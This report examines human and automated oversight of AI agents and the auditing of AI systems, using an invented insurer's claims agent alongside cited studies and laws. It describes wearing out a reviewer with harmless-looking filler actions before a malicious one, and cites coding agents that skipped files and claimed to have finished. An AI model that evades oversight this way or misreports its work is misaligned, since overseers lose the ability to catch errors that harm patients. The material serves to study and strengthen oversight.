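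Some participants' comments suggest that the dashboard drew attention away from the work. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked the agents fewer follow-up questions. Others said that the chore of checking each session had helped them remember what each agent was doing. The same could happen to an insurance examiner whose screen shows eight green lights and two red ones. She would know immediately which agents had stopped but know less about the eight still working, one of which might be writing to the wrong clinic.

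The study also does not show what happens to supervision as the number of agents grows, because participants chose how many to run instead of being assigned a number.

### How many requests fit into an hour

Reviewer capacity, the number of requests a person can examine properly in a given time, is a better basis for staffing than the number of agents. Suppose ten agents each make 12 requests an hour and the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each:

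$$10 \times 12 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}$$

That fills her hour exactly. She has no time to look anything up, ask a colleague or drink a cup of coffee.

Her queue becomes unmanageable before she reaches that point, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Let $\rho$ be the share of her time that requests take up and $t$ the time she needs for each one. If requests arrive at random, and the agents carry on with other claims while they wait, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of

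$$\frac{\rho \, t}{2(1 - \rho)}$$

before she starts on a request.

| Agents | Share of her time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 1 minute |
| 9 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Adding a ninth agent to the existing eight more than doubles the wait. The reviewer's 12 free minutes in every hour keep the queue short, but a manager may see them as room for another agent or two. The growing queue also puts pressure on the reviewer to work faster, which would shorten the wait but make her reviews less careful.

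Thirty seconds is far too little time to check many claims. If a proposed denial takes four minutes to check and an agent proposes 12 an hour, the examiner spends 48 minutes of every hour checking that agent's denials, so she can properly supervise only one agent. Reading everything an agent produces would take even longer. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40.

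Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among their concerns about systems of several agents. Oversight is saturated once reviewers have no attention left for another request. Linked agents could saturate it quickly because they create work for one another. Suppose the insurer divides its claims agent into one that gathers records, one that checks for fraud and one that proposes a decision. Each may raise its own questions about the same claim. The examiner also has to watch for conflicts between agents, such as one closing a records request while another is still waiting for the reply. Ten agents that can all message one another form 45 pairs in which such conflicts might occur.

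Military planners face a similar problem. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that when agents delegate to other agents, failures have consequences sooner, and the operator has more to supervise and understands less of it. They conclude that human oversight can't be assumed just because an operator is present. A claims examiner with 60 files waiting is in much the same position, although claims move more slowly than battles.

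Review also costs money. If an examiner costs the insurer $60 an hour, or $1 a minute, spending one minute on each of the agent's 15,000 daily actions would cost $15,000 a day, or $15 a claim. Reviewing only 120 proposed denials, at four minutes each, would cost $480 a day, or 48 cents a claim.

A more revealing figure is the cost of each mistake that review catches. With $c$ as the cost of a review, $p$ as the share of proposals that are wrong and $d$ as the share of wrong ones that the examiner catches, it is

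$$\frac{c}{p \, d}$$

If each review costs $4, 2% of denials are wrong and the examiner catches half of those, the insurer pays $400 for each wrong denial it prevents. That looks reasonable beside a $900 scan, even before counting the harm to the patient. If the agent improves until only 0.2% of its denials are wrong, the cost per prevented denial rises to $4,000, and it rises further if the examiner checks a more reliable agent less carefully. The insurer then has a stronger financial reason to cut the review, although each wrong denial still harms the patient just as much.

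### Why fewer requests can catch more

Approval fatigue means that extra requests can make a reviewer worse at judging all of them. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose agents produce 200 actions in a day, two of them harmful. Under one arrangement, the reviewer sees all 200. She is tired and rushed, and catches 5% of the harmful ones. Under another, a filter sends her only 20 actions. The filter is imperfect, so those 20 contain an expected 1.6 of the two harmful actions, and she catches 17% of them. The expected numbers of harmful actions caught are

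$$2 \times 0.05 = 0.10 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1.6 \times 0.17 \approx 0.27$$

She catches nearly three times as many by reviewing a tenth of the requests. She could also spend five minutes on each of those 20 requests in the time it would take to review 200 for 30 seconds each.

The 17% and 5% match the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands early and late in a session, but it is unclear how much of that gap is due to fatigue. The example also slightly understates how many harmful actions the reviewer would catch in the longer queue, because she would start the day fresh. If she caught 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% among the other 150, she would catch 0.16 harmful actions on average. She would still catch more with the shorter queue, as long as the filter passed on at least 47% of the harmful actions.

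Both results are still poor. Even with the filter, about 1.7 of the two harmful actions go ahead each day on average. Cutting the number of requests makes better use of a weak reviewer, but the insurer would gain far more by also raising her catch rate.

A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or deploying software, and had a language model score the risk of each. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of requests, after which its reliability fell by 2 percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20%.

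When the system escalated every action to a reviewer who tires after 25 requests, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. The best setting escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, because escalating more tired the reviewer and escalating less let more dangerous actions bypass her. For reviewers who tire after 10 or 50 requests, the best escalation rates were 64% and 72%, respectively.

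Turan says clearly that this is a model, not a study of people. Holding back requests helps in the model because it assumes that reviewers tire in this way. Without fatigue, sending every action to the reviewer would always catch at least as many mistakes. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous or needed approval. An insurer whose agent is wrong 2% of the time would have no reason to copy a 64% escalation rate. Real reviewers also make mistakes from the start, as Anthropic's testers did.

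The simulation also suggests that an attacker could deliberately wear out the reviewer by sending harmless but slightly suspicious actions before a malicious one. In Turan's model, 50 of these filler actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a system that escalated 88% of routine actions. Against a system that escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had sent about 100 filler actions. A dishonest clinic could do the same by submitting dozens of small, odd but valid claims before a large false one. The insurer would notice this more easily if it tracked where the requests reaching its examiners came from.

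### Slowing down, sampling and automating

The insurer could respond to overload by capping each examiner's queue and stopping the agents from starting new claims when it is full. This protects the quality of review, but members wait longer for decisions. If agents propose 150 denials a day and examiners can properly review 120, the backlog grows by 30 a day. After 20 working days it holds 600 claims, which is five days' work. Some of those members would be waiting for treatment, and in California a delay based on medical necessity could itself break the law.

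A cap also has to slow the agents' intake without changing which cases they escalate. If an agent can keep working by sending fewer cases to a person, the insurer's rules or the agent's training can create an incentive to escalate less when examiners are busiest. Hiring more examiners avoids this problem, and the cap at least makes it visible when there are too few examiners.

Sampling needs much less labour. Examiners check a random selection of completed actions to estimate how often the agent goes wrong. But a sample prevents few individual mistakes. If the agent makes 1,000 payments a day, 20 of them wrong, a 5% sample contains one wrong payment on average.

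If examiners check 300 payments correctly and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or ten wrong payments a day. Sampling therefore suits actions that the insurer can partly reverse, such as small payments. It also gives early warning when an update makes the agent worse, but it is a poor substitute for checking denials before they go out.

Review by exception sends a person only the cases flagged as unusual. ParallelPilot's dashboard works this way, and most organisations with many agents will probably need some version of it. Its value depends on what triggers a flag, because a wrong denial often looks routine and may not be flagged.

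Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied how often a better trigger might have been available. They had an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the mistake appeared in the record before the run failed, like the bounced email in the knee scan case. No agent acted on that evidence in 88% of those runs. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error. The mistakes typically started about a fifth of the way through a run.

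An insurer could use this by flagging contradictions in the record instead of relying on the agent to report uncertainty. Such a rule would catch a denial that cites "no response" when the email never arrived. However, Wang and Wen's team looked only at failed runs, so their figures don't show how often successful runs contain contradictions. If many do, the flags would fill the examiner's queue again. The insurer should also send her a random sample of unflagged cases to find out what its rules miss.

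The most obvious way to oversee many agents is to use automated reviewers, because software doesn't tire and can check every action. Automated reviewers have outperformed people in some tests, including Anthropic's. Their main weakness is that they often work from the same information as the agents they check. If a reviewer and an agent both read the clinic's address from the same outdated database, both will wrongly conclude that the clinic ignored two emails.

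An automated reviewer can miss many more errors if it relies on the same bad data as the system it checks. In a hypothetical example, 2% of proposed denials are wrong and the reviewer catches 80% of these, so 0.4% of proposed denials are wrong and still get through. If half of the wrong denials come from shared bad data, and the reviewer catches none of those but still catches 80% of the others, the figure triples to 1.2%.

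Wang and colleagues cite a study in which researchers planted faults in software tools. Agents reported 91% of the obvious errors, but only 59% of the wrong values that looked believable. In another study they cite, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs, and in most of those runs they claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap. The insurer should therefore ask an automated reviewer for a list of what it opened, and check that list against the system's access records.

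The reviewer would be more useful with its own sources, such as a public register where it could look up the clinic's address. Using a model from another supplier may also help, though two models can still draw the same wrong conclusion from the same bad document. In Wang and Wen's study, an AI annotator judged which controls could have reached each mistake. Independent judges that read the unused evidence scored well, as did fresh checks against the outside world. Nobody has yet run those controls on the same failures to see whether they work.

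Automated checks still take up reviewers' time. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At 15,000 actions a day, that rate would produce 60 false alarms, and at four minutes each, those alone would take up half of an examiner's day.

### A missing measurement

None of these studies measures how the share of mistakes a person catches changes with the number of agents she supervises. The robot trials measured workload, the ParallelPilot experiment measured completed tasks, and Turan assumed that attention declines rather than measuring it. Anthropic's data come closest, but they compare reviewers by how many requests they had answered from a single agent. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 practices for testing military systems and left this question for later work, partly because answering it requires experiments with people.

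Until someone runs those experiments, an insurer can't cite drone swarms as evidence that one examiner can safely supervise ten agents. It can calculate how many requests she has time to examine, treat that number as an upper limit, and test her performance below it.

A suitable test would randomly assign examiners to two, five or ten agents and plant the same mix of errors in each group's queue. The insurer would record how many errors the examiners caught, how many correct denials they stopped and how long members waited. The test should also vary the number of requests separately from the number of agents. If an examiner misses as many errors with 60 requests an hour from two agents as with 60 from ten, the volume of work is the likely cause. If she does worse with ten, switching between unrelated agents is probably part of the problem, and giving her fewer agents would help even with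 the same total workload.

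## What does an audit of an AI agent involve?

Planting errors in an examiner's queue tests only one part of the insurer's safeguards. An audit can also cover what the claims agent can access, what it did on past claims, and whether members got the right decisions. An audit's value depends on who chose the questions and how much the insurer let the auditor see.

### Who audits and what they examine

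In an internal audit, an organisation's own staff examine the system. The insurer's audit team already knows the software and can start at once, but it works for the company it may have to criticise. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely publish the results.

In a commissioned audit, the insurer pays an outside firm. The firm has less reason to protect the agent's designers, but it may want the insurer to hire it again, and the insurer usually decides what the firm examines. In an independent audit, someone with no stake in the system, such as a regulator, a university or a newspaper, chooses the questions. Laws often call a commissioned audit "independent" if the firm has no other ties to its client, so readers have to check who set the scope.

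Outside scrutiny can also prompt an internal audit. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones. The company later confirmed this itself, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on audit standards.

Auditors can examine process, technical behaviour or outcomes. A process audit of the insurer would check whether it has a named person in charge, written rules and trained examiners. A technical audit would run test claims through the agent. An outcome audit would decide closed claims again and count the members who wrongly lost money.

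The insurer could do well on process and technical behaviour and still have poor outcomes. Suppose a trained examiner approved every denial and the agent handled 99 of 100 test claims correctly, but the simulated clinic in the test always answered emails within a day. The test would not show the auditor what happens to patients whose real clinic takes two weeks to answer.

### From scope to publication

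The first step in an audit is to decide what it covers. If the insurer asks for an audit of the language model alone, the auditor won't find the outdated clinic address that led the agent to draft a mistaken denial of the knee scan. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error, which means judging a whole system from a part of it. Their proposal concerns companies that develop the most capable AI models, but insurers can make the same mistake. An audit of the claims agent should also cover its tools, the databases it reads, the examiners' screen and the appeals process.

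The auditor should settle the criteria before seeing any results, because the verdict can depend on the measure. For example, US courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose the measures themselves instead of only checking the audited company's.

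The auditor and the insurer then agree on access to records, systems and staff, and the auditor runs the tests. For the claims agent, the auditor could submit 300 invented claims, review a random sample of closed cases, and plant errors in the examiners' queue.

The insurer should have a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor finalises the findings, but not to soften the conclusions. The report should list what the auditor couldn't check. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the auditor found no problem with the payment tool or never saw it. A new California law will require registered auditors to disclose such gaps, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

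The insurer then repairs the faults. The auditor can suggest repairs but shouldn't build them, because next year's audit would cover the auditor's own work. A retest needs new cases as well as the old ones. If the report names 12 clinics with outdated addresses and the insurer corrects only those, the agent will pass a retest on the same claims even if 200 other addresses are wrong.

Publishing the results lets people outside the company use them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and a shorter or redacted version to everyone else. Members of the health plan would benefit most from knowing the rate of wrong denials, the date of the tests and the version of the agent tested.

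### The impact ratio in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of sex and race or ethnicity.

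The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 200 people in one group and 90 of 300 in another:

$$\frac{40/200}{90/300} = \frac{20\%}{30\%} \approx 0.67$$

People in the first group are two-thirds as likely to get through. Federal enforcement agencies such as the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 can keep using the tool but may still face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

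The ratio doesn't show how much of a difference could be due to chance. With these numbers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.92, so a real disparity is likely. If the tool had selected 4 of 20 people and 9 of 30, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the interval would run from 0.24 to 1.87, so the tool could favour either group.

It also doesn't show whether the tool selected the right people. Suppose 30% of each group is qualified. A tool could select all 90 qualified people in the larger group and 60 people at random from the smaller one. Both selection rates would be 30% and the ratio would be a perfect 1, but only about 18 of the 60 would be qualified, and about 42 qualified people in the smaller group would be passed over.

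Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, point out that the ratio also leaves out what people do after the tool has finished. In the first example, managers might hire 4 of the 40 people the tool selected from one group and 18 of the 90 from the other. The hiring rates would be 2% and 6%, a ratio of 0.33, but the published ratio would still be 0.67.

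Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, so they stand to gain from more demanding ones. But their concerns about data are reasonable. According to the National Law Review, the auditor generally has to use the employer's own past data but can use other data if there isn't enough. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino say the law doesn't limit how old the data can be or require it to come from New York, and population figures in some published audits made them suspect that it came from elsewhere. Auditors also depend on the employer to supply honest data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems.

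Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this can exclude the people most at risk, such as Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants. The reason for the exclusion is statistical, since 2% of 500 applicants is only ten people. The auditor must still report the group's selection rate, but combining several years of data might be a better approach.

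The ratio would work badly for insurance claims. In the earlier example, the insurer wrongly denied 1.5% of valid claims from patients of large hospitals and 4% from patients of small clinics. It paid the other 98.5% and 96%, which gives a ratio of 0.97. That looks nearly equal, although patients of small clinics had valid claims denied more than two and a half times as often. When most people get a favourable decision, an auditor needs to compare the rates of unfavourable decisions.

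### Following the agent's actions

An impact ratio needs one result per person, such as "selected" or "rejected". The claims agent takes about 15 actions on each claim, and several of them can harm a member even when the claim isn't denied. Its auditor therefore has to examine how the agent reached each result.

The auditor can start with permissions, by comparing every tool and database the agent can use with what its job requires. The auditor then tries to break the agent's limits in a copy of the system. If an insurer says its agent can't change members' bank details, the auditor tells the test agent to change some and checks the bank record, not the agent's reply. Even if the agent refuses, the auditor should send the same command directly to the tool. If the tool accepts it, only the model's refusal protects members, and a replacement model may not refuse.

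The tool-call log records the exact commands that the agent sends to other software and the responses it receives. The auditor can check this log against records that other organisations keep. For example, if a bank's ledger contains a payment with no matching tool call, either the log is incomplete or something other than the agent made the payment.

Some harm is visible only in the complete record of actions on a claim. The auditor should sample from all claims that members opened, because a sample of only paid and denied claims would miss a member who gave up after a third request for the same letter.

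Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, lists six kinds of information that a good record contains: the decision's context, its logic, its links to other systems, signs of its quality, any human override, and timing that nobody can secretly alter. A system that follows fixed rules produces five of these almost automatically. Solozobov argues that an agent does not fully provide any of them without extra design work, because it spreads a decision over many steps and often over several companies' software. The argument rests on analysis rather than measurements of real logs. An insurer that plans its logging carefully may do much better.

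A log that lets an auditor rerun a decision may not be enough to judge that decision. A fixed-rule system gives the same answer when the facts and rules are the same, but an agent may choose different steps when the auditor reruns the knee scan claim, and the clinic's address may have changed since. The insurer therefore has to save what the agent saw at the time, including the policy wording, the address and the bounced email.

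An auditor needs to test human approvals separately. A log can show who approved a denial and how long the file was open, but Solozobov concedes that such records can't show whether a review was real or ceremonial. The auditor can get better evidence by re-deciding a sample of approved denials and by planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

The audit also has to account for later versions of the agent. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. They propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of fast-changing settings.

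The insurer would have to decide which changes to the agent require new tests. If every small edit to the agent's instructions cancelled the whole audit, the agent would almost never have a valid one. A new payment tool might require retesting payments, while a new language model would justify repeating all the tests.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent trials and the agent doesn't fail once. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the auditor sets that chance to 5%:

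$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and for 300 trials it gives a rate of about 1%. If each trial tests one action, the result is compatible with 10,000 failures in a million actions. The claims agent takes 15,000 actions a day, so it would reach a million in just over two months.

The true rate may be far lower than 1%, or even zero, but 300 trials are too few to establish that. The auditor would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to bring the limit down to one failure in 10,000 actions. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

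The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor runs 30 claims ten times each, and the agent always handles the same claim in the same way. The 300 runs then count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% rather than 1%.

The trials must also resemble the agent's real work. If none of the test claims involves a bounced email, the auditor won't learn how the agent handles one. An auditor can choose difficult cases to find more faults, but the failure rate on those cases won't match the rate in ordinary work. It makes sense to test both ordinary and difficult cases and report the results separately.

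For the most serious actions, reading the code may be a better method than counting failures. If the auditor can confirm that the payment tool contains a fixed limit and that the agent has no other way to pay, that is better evidence than 300 refusals. However, the auditor can read the code only if the insurer grants access.

### Outside access, logs and full access

An auditor with black-box access can give a system inputs and see its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this much access, because it produces direct evidence about the actual system and works for any type of model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits also need access to the model's inner workings, which allows stronger attacks on it, and documents about its development,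 which help auditors decide what to test. The two positions are compatible because the first sets only a minimum.

Outsiders can learn less about the claims agent than about a public chatbot. A researcher can ask a chatbot thousands of questions, but filing 300 invented insurance claims could be fraud. The researcher could collect denial letters from members instead. The letters might prove that some denials were wrong, but people with a grievance are more likely to send theirs, so the letters wouldn't show how often the insurer makes mistakes. They also wouldn't show whether the agent or the examiner caused those mistakes.

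People who sue an employer face a similar lack of access. Under one US test for discrimination in hiring, a claimant must show that a practice harms a protected group more than others. If the employer proves a business need for the practice, the claimant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. For an AI tool, this could mean training an alternative model, which few claimants can afford.

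In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a method that takes fewer resources. The claimant trains as few as seven small models and measures how much accuracy each one loses when it selects groups at more equal rates. The claimant then uses a formula to estimate the best trade-off available to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model falls well short of that, a fairer one with similar accuracy probably exists.

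The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. Cen and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. The method applies to systems that classify people, and its formula can't show whether an agent made a reasonable effort to contact a clinic.

| Access to the claims agent | What the auditor can establish | What remains uncertain |
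|---|---|---|
| Outside only | That particular members received wrong decisions | How often this happens, and why |
| Logs and case files | Where an error began, how often recorded errors occur, and what the examiner had on her screen | Events that nobody logged, and situations that haven't arisen yet |
| Full system access | How the agent responds when one fact changes, and whether limits and stop controls work | Rare failures, later versions, and evidence that the insurer hides |

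With full access, the auditor could run the knee scan claim in an isolated copy, once with the old clinic address and once with the new one. If the agent proposes a denial only with the old address, the auditor has found the cause. With logs alone, the auditor would suspect that cause but couldn't confirm it as directly.

Even an auditor with full access to the insurer's systems usually can't see inside the language model, because the insurer rents it from a supplier. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that uses such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That seems right for hidden weaknesses that could affect any customer, but an auditor can find an outdated address without seeing inside the model.

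Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The lowest level matches the best current practice. Auditors at the second level see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. An ordinary audit today therefore gives limited protection against an insurer that hides evidence.

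Access also has to protect members' privacy, because the claims agent's logs contain medical records. The auditor could read the logs on the insurer's premises, or use copies with the names removed where the tests allow it.

### Which audits the law requires

Some laws focus on the company that develops an AI system, and others on how an organisation uses it. Even if the claims agent's developer is well audited, the insurer could still run the agent on a bad database.

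| Legal model | Developer or deployed use | Who carries out the audit | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Deployed use in hiring and promotion | An outside auditor | A summary of the results |
| EU Digital Services Act | Large online platforms in operation | An outside auditor | A report, possibly with redactions |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the provider's system before sale or use | Usually the provider itself | Registration details, not full test results |
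| Bank model validation | Deployed use in a bank | People who didn't build the model | Usually nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of advanced models | An outside auditor | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | Either, if an audit concerns compliance with state law | A registered outside auditor | Information about the auditor |

New York City's Local Law 144 covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretionary decisions, as CIO Dive reports. JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* explains that auditors don't count as independent if they helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in it. The State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit described in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

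The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay for these audits, which cover their legal duties on matters such as illegal content and the systems that recommend posts. If an audit isn't fully positive, the company has a month to report how it will respond to the recommendations, or to justify not following them. This duty to respond would be useful for AI agents that handle health insurance claims, but the Act doesn't cover health insurers.

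The AI Act requires a conformity assessment of a high-risk system before the provider puts it on the market or into use. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring and health insurance pricing, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Outside organisations called notified bodies assess some biometric systems and many regulated products, such as higher-risk medical devices. A substantial change to the system generally requires a new assessment. The Act also requires technical documents and logs, which Verma and colleagues see as part of making a system auditable. An outside auditor could later use those records, including for systems the provider assessed itself.

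In bank model validation, people who didn't develop the model check its design, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They may work for the bank, but they need enough independence and authority to challenge the developers. Validation covers the bank's own use of a model, even if a supplier built it. This approach would suit the claims agent fairly well if the insurer's validators also tested the agent's tools and permissions, although the current US guidance excludes agents.

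The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of advanced models to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California's nor New York's law on such developers requires independent audits.

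The Illinois auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on site. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit report.

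Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. The audit goes further than a company's own statement, but it tests compliance with the Act, which largely means checking whether the developer follows a safety plan it wrote itself. The plan concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an auditor could approve it without looking at any insurance claims.

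California's AB 1405 regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to have an audit. The state must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not audit systems that they materially helped to design. Accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional standards.

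Registration won't prove that an auditor is good. Applicants describe their methods and any qualifications, but the law doesn't make them pass an examination. The law bars individual auditors from seeking a job with the client during an audit, but not afterwards. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for moves in both directions, because the prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as a fee can.

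Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813. CIO Dive says SB 813 establishes how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Before the bill passed, its June 2026 amended version called for a commission to write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced one for safety. Shared standards would help, because two registered auditors could otherwise test the same claims agent in very different ways.

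If the invented insurer operated in California, it might hire a firm to check that only qualified professionals decide whether care is medically necessary, as SB 1120 requires. From 2029, that firm would probably have to register under AB 1405. But AB 1405 wouldn't require the insurer to hire an auditor, and the firm could check compliance with SB 1120 without measuring how many valid claims the insurer denies for missing paperwork. The insurer would have to add that measurement to the audit's scope. It would also need a contract requiring the model's supplier to announce changes in advance, so that the auditor can repeat the tests before the new version handles members' claims.

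## Do audits improve the systems they examine?

An audit improves an AI system only if someone acts on what the auditor finds. Researchers need to distinguish whether the auditor found a fault, whether someone repaired it, whether people were better off, and whether the gain lasted. They have documented many faults and some repairs, but have rarely followed what happened to the people affected.

The difference between what an audit finds and what it improves can be large. Suppose the invented insurer wrongly denies 180 of 9,000 valid claims in a month, and an auditor traces 60 of those denials to outdated clinic addresses. The insurer corrects half of the addresses, which would prevent 30 wrong denials, but the agent misreads a date in ten of those claims, so only 20 more members get their money. A year later some clinics have moved again, and the gain has shrunk to ten claims. The auditor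 was right about all 60 denials, but the share of valid claims that the insurer denies has fallen only from 2% to 1.9%.

### Two audits that led to repairs

The best-known before-and-after figures come from audits of software that classified faces as male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018 as *Gender Shades*.

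Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the percentage-point gap between each product's error rate for the group it classified worst and its error rate for the group it classified best.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
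| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

The three named companies all released new versions within about six months of receiving the audit results. IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit in their announcements, which is good evidence that it influenced them.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also chose which companies to name based on market position and other factors, rather than at random. The publicity reached everyone in the industry, including Kairos, whose founder responded publicly. The audit very probably sped up the repairs, but the figures aren't enough to determine how much the gaps would have narrowed by 2018 without it.

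The repairs were also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit of face-analysis products, found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task auditors had publicly tested them on. Companies may mainly fix what they expect someone to test again. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many products still produced far more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. None of these studies measured whether the repairs prevented wrongful arrests or refusals of service.

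Another audit published in 2019, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, came closer to measuring people's welfare. It examined a health-risk algorithm that US hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, and compared patients' risk scores with their medical records at a large hospital. At the score that automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

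The disparity arose because the algorithm's designers had it predict future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The company that made the algorithm then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the researchers and the company changed the prediction target to a mix of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They ran both versions on the same patients, so the new target must have caused the fall, a firmer conclusion than the face-analysis study allows. But the figures are calculations on past records, and the study doesn't report how many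 more Black patients got extra care or whether their health improved.

In both cases the product was a model that classified or scored people, and its maker could fix it centrally. The insurer has less control over its claims agent, because an error may come from a clinic directory that someone else maintains.

### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 was meant to make audits routine, but few employers published one. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers for the required bias audits and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

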